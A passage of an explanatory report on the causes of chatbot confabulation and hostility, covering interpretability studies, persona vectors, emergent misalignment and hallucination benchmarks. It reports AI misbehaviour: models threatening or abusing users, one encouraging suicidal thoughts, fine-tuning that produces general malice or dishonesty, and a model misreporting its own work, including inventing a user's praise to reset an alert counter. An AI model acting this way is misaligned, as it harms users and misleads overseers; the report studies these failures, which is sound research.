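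Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more compliant. They more readily accepted false premises, such as a question that assumed cats have feathers, followed misleading text, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and helped with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a tendency to give users what they ask for, even when that means saying something false. If so, confabulation shares a cause with flattery and unsafe obedience. Gao and colleagues did not test insults, and a tendency to comply would hardly explain abuse that no user requested. The next section describes "persona vectors", a set of internal directions that includes one linked to hallucination.

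Two later studies cast doubt on whether there is a special set of hallucination neurons. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in the same way on six subjects, including law, science and computer code. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but 0.563 on other subjects, little better than guessing. However, in several tasks the model had to classify something, such as the mood of a financial news item or whether code contained a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so the detectors may have failed to transfer because the tasks involved different sorts of mistake.

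Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection worked again, especially on biomedical questions, where AUROC was above 0.95. But in Gemma 3 4B, the activity of 19 of the 22 neurons closely matched that of other neurons, and retraining the detector on resampled data often selected a different set. The chosen neurons therefore appear to be a few of many that track fabrication, rather than its cause. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on trivia and 0.9 on biomedical questions, which is odd if they mainly cause false answers, although extra refusals could explain some of the drop.

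### Semantic entropy

Researchers can also look for signs of guessing without opening the model. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues use to detect arbitrary answers, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The researcher asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as one. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

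semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times where the retired piano tuner from the earlier example was born.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Leeds 10 times | 0 |
| Leeds 9 times, Hull once | 0.33 |
| Leeds 4 times, Hull 3, York 2, Bath 1 | 1.28 |
| ten different towns | 2.30 |

The researcher sets an entropy threshold and treats answers above it as probable guesses. With a threshold of 1, the last two rows would count as guesses and the first two would not. Marín gives the method's reported AUROC as 0.79, using 5 to 20 answers per question, which means that a false answer had higher entropy than a correct one about four times in five.

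Semantic entropy misses wrong answers that a model repeats every time, and it also struggles to recognize questions that can't be answered from the information given. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it, its average AUROC for telling these questions from answerable ones ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 across the ten models. A detector using the activations of the model parts they had identified averaged 0.864, though it had the advantage of training on similar questions.

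### Wrong answers on known facts

Models sometimes answer wrongly even though they can state the relevant facts. In a July 2026 test, Hu, Tong and colleagues paired scientists with similar careers and wrote descriptions that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*). For example, a model might have to say whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi was the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The models had no web access, and the researchers asked them separately about the deciding fact for each scientist to check whether they knew it.

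| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Share of errors where the model knew both facts (less / more reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% / 45% |

The last column can be misleading. Gemini knew both facts for about 97% of the 2,925 questions, so most of its few errors were bound to fall in that group. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have affected its score. The error rate among questions where the model knew both facts is more informative. Claude, with less reasoning, still got 19% of these wrong, compared with 40% of the others.

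When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when the prompt supplied them, but often failed to retrieve and apply them unaided.

Hu and colleagues argue that strong associations from training, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, override the condition in the question. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 practical questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

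In the scientist test, the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame alone does not explain the mistakes. A more specific association might still be responsible, but checking would require counting associations in the companies' training text, which Hu and colleagues could not see. Their questions also forced a choice between two options, so the test shows how models misuse knowledge but not how often they invent facts in open conversation.

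Hu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on these errors in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and it did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 (chance is 0.5). Three detectors that read the model's activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.987, but it was given the evidence that the model had to recall.

In October 2026 Kim and colleagues measured how often rewording a question corrects a wrong answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions and retried each failure with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five sampling settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, meaning the model answered correctly under at least one condition. Another 36% were wrong every time with no sign of doubt, and 2% were classified as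 expressed uncertainty. The classification stabilized after about ten rewordings.

The researchers then added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know". The share of semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%, but the share of questions that the models always answered wrongly and confidently fell from 36% to 4%, while expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The models could apparently express some doubt, when invited to, about most of the facts they could not produce under any wording. This is consistent with an internal signal of ignorance that is usually too weak to stop an answer. However, a question counted as uncertain if a model expressed doubt even once, so the models may still have guessed most of the time.

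Correct answers were rare even among the semantic illusions, where Gemma answered the median question correctly on 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. A user who asks once will usually get the wrong answer, and asking again in the same words may not reveal the error. This may be why semantic entropy, which is measured by repeating one wording, can miss errors that a different wording would correct.

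Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confident errors that no rewording could fix. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of those confident errors. Comparing several answers worked best for correcting semantic illusions, while reading activations worked best for detecting the confident errors. A developer who reports one overall hallucination rate could therefore lower it greatly without doing much about facts the model lacks.

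### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Most of the experiments on activations used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, because researchers can download them and run them cheaply. Outsiders cannot read the activations of GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model whose internal mechanism these studies describe, and it dates from 2024.

The familiarity signal is the finding most likely to carry over to other models, since it appears in Claude and in several families of open models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish family of models, found that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Larger models stored more facts but had little room to improve on this test. Larger models should therefore have fewer gaps in what they know about familiar names,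 but the switch may not be any better at detecting the gaps that remain.

Some of the other patterns also hold in bigger models. Nguyen and colleagues' detector brought similar improvements in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 in one with 123 billion. But behaviour seems to be harder to control in larger models. Steering had less effect in the two larger models that Ferrando and colleagues tried, and amplifying the hallucination neurons changed the behaviour of the three larger models tested less steeply than that of the three smaller ones.

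The percentages are much less likely than the mechanisms to hold for other models. Kim and colleagues' 62% comes from two modest models, and a model that has learned more facts could have a very different mix of errors. Hu and colleagues found errors on known facts in commercial models, but they observed only the answers, so the internal causes may differ from those seen in small models. Extra reasoning reduced Claude's errors by almost three-quarters in their test. Most of the experiments on activations examined models that answer immediately, and the choice between answering and abstaining may work differently in a model that first writes several pages of reasoning.

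## Experiments on what makes a model hostile to people

Researchers who study hostility usually start with the character the model is portraying, whereas those who study fabrication look for the moment when the model should have declined to answer. A pretrained model can continue a villain's threats as readily as a nurse's advice, because its training text contains both. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general theory of chatbots on this ability in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, and credit others with earlier versions of the idea.

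According to the theory, a model learns in pretraining to imitate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional people and robots from films. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which the researchers call the Assistant. A chatbot's replies are what this character would say, so the character's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

The theory also predicts that rewarding a reply in training will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it, including on other subjects. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

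### What the theory implies about insults

Marks and colleagues' theory suggests several ways a chatbot could become abusive, though they make no explicit prediction about insults. The simplest is that the chatbot imitates a person, who would lose their temper in the Assistant's position. Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content, although the researchers know of nothing in their post-training that directly rewards this. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and seems to play worse when it does. Yuanbao's impatience with its users could be the same kind of imitation.

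A chatbot might also copy the hostility of fictional machines. The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and many AIs in fiction, such as HAL 9000, are hostile to people. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and others added descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's pretraining text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Gemini's "Please die" message addressed the student as "human", as machines do in films, which is weak evidence that it was copying them.

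Models also tend to continue as they began. If somebody forces a reply to open with "Sure, here's", the model usually helps, because a character who has agreed to a request will probably carry it out. Likewise, a reply that opens with an insult should continue to be insulting. This could explain why people who continued Gemini's conversation received more abuse.

The researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model is an alien actor, nicknamed a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. Post-training might also create a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, training a chatbot to hold users' attention could produce a mechanism that tries out characters until one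 works, and that character might be cruel. Or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant goes bad, even though the assistant in the story doesn't plan to. Giving the Assistant a kind character should prevent most insults if the operating-system view is right, but it might not be enough on the other views.

The theory is hard to refute because Marks and colleagues count humanlike behaviour as evidence for it but attribute strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the model's limited ability to play its role. They also admit that current methods may be better at finding internal patterns inherited from pretraining than patterns learned later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

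### Persona vectors

A model's whole character is hard to measure, so many researchers study one trait at a time. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil", hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily).

To find the direction for "evil", researchers write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be malicious, and the other discourages malice. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 replies. The researchers then average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract:

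evil vector = average activations under malicious prompts − average activations under the opposite prompts

The subtraction removes what the two sets of replies have in common, such as the topics of the questions. Researchers can use the result to steer a model or to monitor it by measuring how far its activations lie in the "evil" direction.

In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper that reviews this research, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that Chen's team found seven vectors in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including four for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding a vector produced the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The vectors also predicted how further training would change a model's personality.

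Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, later measured the strength of this effect by steering OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and having another model rate its output for evil from 0 to 100. The average score was 1.6 without steering and about 13 points higher with it. Steering raised the score by about 22 points in dialogue but only 7 in stories. Scores varied widely, so these averages probably combine many harmless replies with a few vicious ones.

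Steering a model harder towards hostility also starts to make its text incoherent. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that the usual steering method could raise Qwen2.5-7B's average score for evil only to about 14 out of 100 if the text had to remain coherent. Steering just three attention heads in one layer worked better for most traits. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed even when the model's replies had become incoherent, so a steering study that relies on such a test can miss the damage.

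### A common cause or a common method?

One method finds directions for both evil and hallucination, and some evidence suggests that hostility and fabrication have a common cause. Beckmann and Butlin report that these directions shift together when developers train a model further, and Izawa and colleagues found that the same three heads contributed most to both traits.

But those three heads also contributed most to humour, passion and helplessness, the other traits the team tested alongside sycophancy. They seem to control a model's manner in general. Switching them off weakened the traits but left the model's score on the knowledge test about the same. In Qwen, steering worked best at a different layer for hallucination than for the other traits, and hallucination was the only trait for which steering changed the knowledge score by more than half a per cent.

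The method for obtaining the hallucination vector has a more basic problem. Researchers tell the model to make things up, then compare its activations with those from replies in which they told it not to. The resulting direction may represent following an instruction to invent, which a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has not received. Steering along this direction can make a model fabricate, but ordinary confabulation may have a different cause, such as the misfiring familiarity signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

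Comparing the directions of two traits' vectors does not show whether the traits share a cause either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, could reduce sycophancy. The best of these were 68% as effective as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in a Gemma model and 98% as effective in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The paper warns that this difference does not prove that the vectors work through different mechanisms. A small angle between the evil and hallucination vectors would likewise not prove that those traits share a cause.

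A better test would steer a model towards evil and count its errors on factual questions, then steer it towards hallucination and count its insults. It would also need to steer the model by the same amount towards a harmless trait, such as humour. Izawa and colleagues' coherence score, which penalises both hallucination and confusion, fell whichever trait they amplified. An "evil" model might therefore make more false statements because steering damaged it rather than because it was malicious.

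### Drift from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked whether the replies were in character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and for the models' ordinary replies, then calculated

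Assistant Axis = average for ordinary replies − average for all roles

Consultants and reviewers lie near the Assistant end of this axis, and hermits and ghosts lie near the other. A separate map of 240 traits had a similar main direction, with "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. The researchers could also examine the pretrained version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and its map of roles was nearly identical. This supports the theory that post-training selects a character from an existing range.

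To measure drift, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and calculated the average's position on the axis. A falling value means that the model is moving away from its usual character. Models stayed near the Assistant end during coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks. They drifted when users confided strong emotions or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in distress and drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range (see the section on remedies), the model's replies were less harmful, which suggests that the drift helped cause the harm.

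Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing's behaviour, but these results suggest that the subject of a conversation matters too. A short conversation about the chatbot's own nature might cause more drift than hours of work on code.

However, a model that drifts does not necessarily become hostile. The axis shows how far a model has moved from its usual character but not which character it has moved towards. Models that Lu and colleagues steered away from the Assistant became more willing to claim other identities, and stronger steering often made them mystical and theatrical. The roles least like the Assistant include poets and pirates as well as narcissists and zealots. Llama's reply to the distressed user was dangerous, but a model can encourage suicide through excessive agreement as easily as through contempt.

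### Narrow training, general malice

Bad training can make a model hostile in a more lasting way. The researcher Jan Betley was *fine-tuning* a model, or training it further on a relatively small set of examples, to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment. He happened to ask it about its alignment, meaning whether its aims were good for people, and it answered that it was misaligned.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Beckmann and Butlin report that the model gave malicious answers to half of the test questions, including violent recommendations and hostile statements about humanity. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave none. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Dunefsky and Cohan produced it by teaching a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a folder, and the model named Hitler when asked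 whom it would invite to dinner.

According to the persona selection model, somebody who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. If this is right, training on the same code should do less damage when the user has asked for it, since supplying it is then merely helpful. Marks and colleagues report that training on insecure code does not produce general malice when the prompts explicitly request it. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a theory based only on the code would predict the same result in both cases.

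Miles Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence in GPT-4o's activations, where a "toxic persona" pattern became more active after such training. Malicious behaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened something the model already had. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that training shifts a model along an existing direction more easily than it teaches the model one narrow bad habit.

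Malice doesn't always involve insults, since a manipulative character can be charming. Chen's team found the closest link between the two when they broke the evil vector down into smaller patterns, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

Emergent misalignment is also the best evidence in these studies that falsehood and hostility are linked. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained to give wrong answers to medical questions goes on to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. But the link may depend on what the false answers suggest about the speaker. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may well be cruel or sarcastic, while someone who guesses a birthday probably means no harm, so training that rewards such guesses need not make a model hostile.

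### Threatened egotism

If post-training only selects among existing characters, pretrained models should already contain hostile ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. Pretrained models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the description.

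The researchers could extract a working vector for evil after about 0.22% of pretraining. It might have formed earlier, when the model could not yet write coherently enough for the method to work. The evil vector was soon close to full strength, whereas the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining. They suggest that evil is common online and simple to express, while humour takes more skill. The vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel, so the two traits may be connected. The study did not include hallucination.

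Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot. Training on example conversations weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, probably because the examples were polite. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only at the next stage, when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. No stage of post-training removed the vectors. A polite chatbot can therefore still be capable of abuse, even though its training has made abuse less likely.

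The researchers also sorted the evil text into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister. *Instrumental evil* is harm as a means to an end, *idealism* is harm for a supposedly moral cause, *sadism* is harm for pleasure, and *threatened egotism* is attacking people after being challenged. Threatened egotism closely matches Bing's attack on Matt O'Brien and MJ Rathbun's on Scott Shambaugh, which both followed criticism or rejection.

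Threatened egotism was rare throughout pretraining, while sadism became more common early on. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts affect these proportions. In one prompt, Alex finds a neighbour's wallet full of cash, which gives him an opportunity to steal but doesn't threaten his pride. To find out how readily a model portrays threatened egotism, researchers would have to write situations in which somebody criticises or rejects the character.

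### Losing composure under abuse

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how models respond to criticism. They wanted to know whether ordinary-looking training data could cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. They cite an example from a commercial product, Anthropic's finding that a set of training examples about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

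The researchers used an automated search to create small sets of about 150 questions and answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on each set. One of the eight behaviours they looked for was loss of composure. They sent the model 80 hostile messages, including rants in capital letters, personal insults and complaints that a fourth attempt had failed. Another model scored each reply from 0 (calm) to 1 (a clear loss of control).

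Before this extra training, the model's average score was below 0.06. The search found 1,279 sets of examples that raised that score. One set began with advice on houseplants for a dark flat and on dealing with a lazy coworker. After the model was trained on this set, 11 of its 80 replies showed at least a slight loss of composure, although its average score was still only 0.059.

These scores combine reactions against the model itself, such as despair or endless apologies, with reactions against the user, such as anger, sarcasm or insults. Ye and colleagues describe one model that responded to criticism with repetitive apologies, which might irritate users but don't attack them. The totals don't show how many of the 1,279 sets made the model insult people.

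A separate test measured how often the model threatened the user, using 96 prompts that ranged from routine requests to open conflict. Before the extra training, the model answered each prompt four times, and the scoring model detected no threats. The researchers then trained it on one set of examples that included a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* and an explanation of the offside rule in football. Afterwards, it threatened the user in three of 96 replies.

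Across all eight behaviours, 72% of the sets had the same side effect on all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters. But the effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. In a follow-up with 18 behaviours, almost every set that produced its intended side effect also produced at least one other. Loss of composure may therefore be part of a wider change in the model rather than a separate fault that developers could find and remove.

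It is hard to tell from reading the training examples how they will affect a model. In 63% of attempts, machine-learning researchers who read samples correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused, when guessing would have succeeded in 50%. If a company accidentally trained its chatbot on such data, its staff would probably not notice the problem by reading the data.

### Copying the tone of the conversation

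A simpler explanation for hostile replies is that models copy the tone of the text they are given. Angry messages online often get angry answers, so a model trained to predict text should learn this pattern. Microsoft gave this as one reason for Bing's behaviour.

The model's three threats in Ye and colleagues' example look like copies of the users' own threats, turned back on them. One user demanded correct recipe measurements and threatened to report the conversation and have the model scrapped. The model replied that if the user made a mistake in the recipe, it would scrap the conversation and report the user. When another user threatened to have the model deleted from every server, it threatened to terminate that user's account.

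Yet the same model had made no threats before the extra training, although some of the prompts were just as hostile, so provocation alone was not enough to produce them. Post-training may have taught the model to stay calm, and the new examples may have weakened that training enough for a tendency to copy the user's hostility to appear. Copying also fits poorly with Chu and colleagues' study of companion chatbots, which found only a weak relationship between harassment in a user's message and in the reply. And copying can't explain the abuse that users reported receiving after polite requests in the Gemini and Yuanbao cases.

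The two explanations are also hard to tell apart because people often answer an insult with an insult, so a model that is portraying an irritable person will seem to copy the user's tone. Researchers could show a model a bitter argument between two strangers and ask it for a neutral summary. If the model copies tone, some of the bitterness should appear in its reply to the user. If it is portraying a character who reacts to mistreatment, the reply should stay polite, because nobody has mistreated the character. They could then send the same abuse directly to the model, with system prompts describing either a patient character or a touchy one. A large difference between the replies would favour the persona explanation.

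### What remains unknown about the famous incidents

No company has published the activations from a famous hostile reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bing, Gemini or Yuanbao had drifted from its usual character when it became abusive. The axis study fits some of these cases better than others. O'Brien's questions to Bing about its own mistakes and future resemble the questions about a model's workings that cause drift. But the student using Gemini was doing homework, and one of the Yuanbao users wanted help with code. Such tasks kept the models in Lu and colleagues' study close to the Assistant.

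Steering experiments show that changing a model's activations can make it hostile, but something else may have caused the hostility in a particular conversation. Emergent misalignment may not explain real incidents either, because researchers produced it by training models on harmful examples, and there is no evidence that Google or Tencent did so. Ye and colleagues show that harmless-looking examples can also produce it, at least in small models. However, they counted side effects that appeared in several of about 80 to 100 replies. An insult that appears once in a million conversations could be a chance result of sampling from a model that has not drifted.

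xAI tested which of Grok's instructions made a difference, but its results fit both explanations. One instruction told Grok to reflect the tone of a post, which directly calls for copying, and others told it to be blunt and unafraid of giving offence, which describes a character.

A company that has kept the model and the full conversation could replay the conversation many times. It could measure the activations just before the first abusive word, since later measurements would partly reflect the abuse itself. If the activations had already moved away from the Assistant in the abusive runs but not in the polite ones, drift would be a plausible cause. The company could then hold the activations in their normal range and check whether the abuse became rarer.

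## Benchmarks and audits

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same questions, so researchers can use a benchmark to calculate an error rate, which they cannot do from court records or screenshots. Developers publish many of their results in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Other organisations run leaderboards that rank models from different developers.

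### Counting wrong answers

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Suppose that two invented models each get the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 47% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 17% |
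| Correct minus wrong | +5 | +30 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it gives four and a half times as many false answers. Any of the three percentages could serve as a hallucination rate. False answers as a share of all questions show how likely a user is to get a false answer, and as a share of answers given, they show how likely a given answer is to be false. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. This last rate can be high even for a model that seldom lacks the right answer. A model with 90 correct answers, nine wrong ones and one abstention would have a rate of 90%, although it answered only nine questions in 100 falsely.

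None of these numbers distinguishes a confabulation from a semantic illusion or from a misconception that the model learned from its training text, because the marker sees only that the answer is wrong.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

SimpleQA's questions each have one short answer, which makes them easy to mark. PersonQA, another test OpenAI uses, asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reported results for both in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it has since retired.

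| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

In ChatGPT these models could search the web, but scores this low on short factual questions suggest that they answered from memory.

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, although it was newer and more capable. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones, but wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. The system card does not state what the hallucination rate is a share of. If it is a share of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of them and o3 on only 8%. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. More of its additional answers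 were wrong than right, so o3 was not simply giving correct answers where o1 had abstained. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

A test like PersonQA can include only people about whom the testers know the truth, so it provides little evidence about private citizens such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, for whom no public record exists to check answers against. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided this problem by asking 29 models about his own life. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. This is encouraging, but he is only one person, and there is usually more information online about an academic than about a private citizen.

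Tests with short questions also miss the errors in long answers. FActScore, a method from 2023, breaks a long answer into single claims and checks each one against a reference collection, such as an encyclopedia. If a biography contains 20 claims and the collection supports 17, it scores 85%. Adding ten supported claims would raise the score to 90%, even if the three unsupported claims remained. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of checking is precise but works only where a suitable collection exists, which excludes most advice and forecasts.

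### Subtracting marks for errors

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention scores zero. By Kalai and colleagues' threshold calculation, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. The questions cover 41 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models answer them without web search.

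At launch, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude models did better overall because they hallucinated less.

In early 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%. But the share of wrong answers fell from about 40% to 22%, which raised the net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 16 to 33. Google had apparently made the model guess less often without much changing the number of facts it could produce. That spring Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had taken the lead in accuracy with 57%, but it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, so its net score was only 20.

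A low hallucination rate can mislead too. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In one ranking from around September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. This tiny model can store few facts, so it must have declined to answer most of the test.

### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its test to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removing questions that had become too easy. Models from Google and Anthropic scored highest on the new version.

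| Model, without web search | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 |

Artificial Analysis publishes the net scores and some of the accuracy and hallucination rates, and the other figures are calculated from them. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. When Fable 5.1 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. It was not in the top three on net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

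OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the September ranking, which used the old questions. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra answered at most 21% of the questions incorrectly, and Fable 5.1 about 24%. Scores on the old and new questions are not comparable. Both rankings also predate Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

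A model's score can depend on who runs the test, even when the version is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives Mythos 5.1 a net score equivalent to 57. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, only 43 that month. Anthropic used only the public questions, which make up a tenth of the test. Fable's safeguards also pass some requests to another Claude model, which is called *fallback*. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran the earlier Fable 5 on a different set of tests. At that rate, fallback could explain the whole gap only if nearly every switch turned a right answer into a wrong one. Differences in settings or marking may account for the rest. The 14-point gap is larger than the one between first and third place in October,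 so it makes little sense to rank a developer's own score against a rival's leaderboard score.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. The same happened between o1 and o3, though the net score barely changed between the two Mythos models.

Most people don't use chatbots for trivia without web search. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI was measuring hallucination on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using a second model with web access to find factual errors in the replies. This gives a better idea of what users encounter, but unlike trivia questions, these prompts don't come with agreed answers, so the result depends on the second model's judgment.

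Factual questions also miss false claims about a model's own work, such as o3's story about its laptop. Anthropic looked for these in training records with a classifier that flags a final report if it contradicts what the model did. On the same set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. In internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic found such erratic behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the outputs it monitored.

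### Testing for personal remarks

System cards have long included scores for harassment, but these mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. In OpenAI's 2025 card, testers asked for threatening or harassing text and an automatic grader checked whether the model produced any. The three models passed 99–100% of the standard prompts and 88–90% of a harder set. A model could pass every prompt and still threaten or harass a user who hadn't asked for such text. Gemini wrote "Please die" in reply to homework questions, which tests of this kind don't include.

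The same card describes a test closer to the subject of this report. Testers showed the models photographs of people and asked questions that a photograph cannot answer, such as "who is more dangerous?" or what job a woman has. OpenAI calls an answer to such a question an *ungrounded inference*. Any such answer would be a confabulation, and a guess about who is dangerous would also be a baseless judgment of a person. On prompts designed to trick the models, o3 avoided these answers 92% of the time and o4-mini 81%. A companion test asked the models to identify people from photographs, as Grok claimed to do with the woman in the video. On the tricky prompts, o3 passed 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%. Both tests cover strangers in photographs but not the person using the chatbot.

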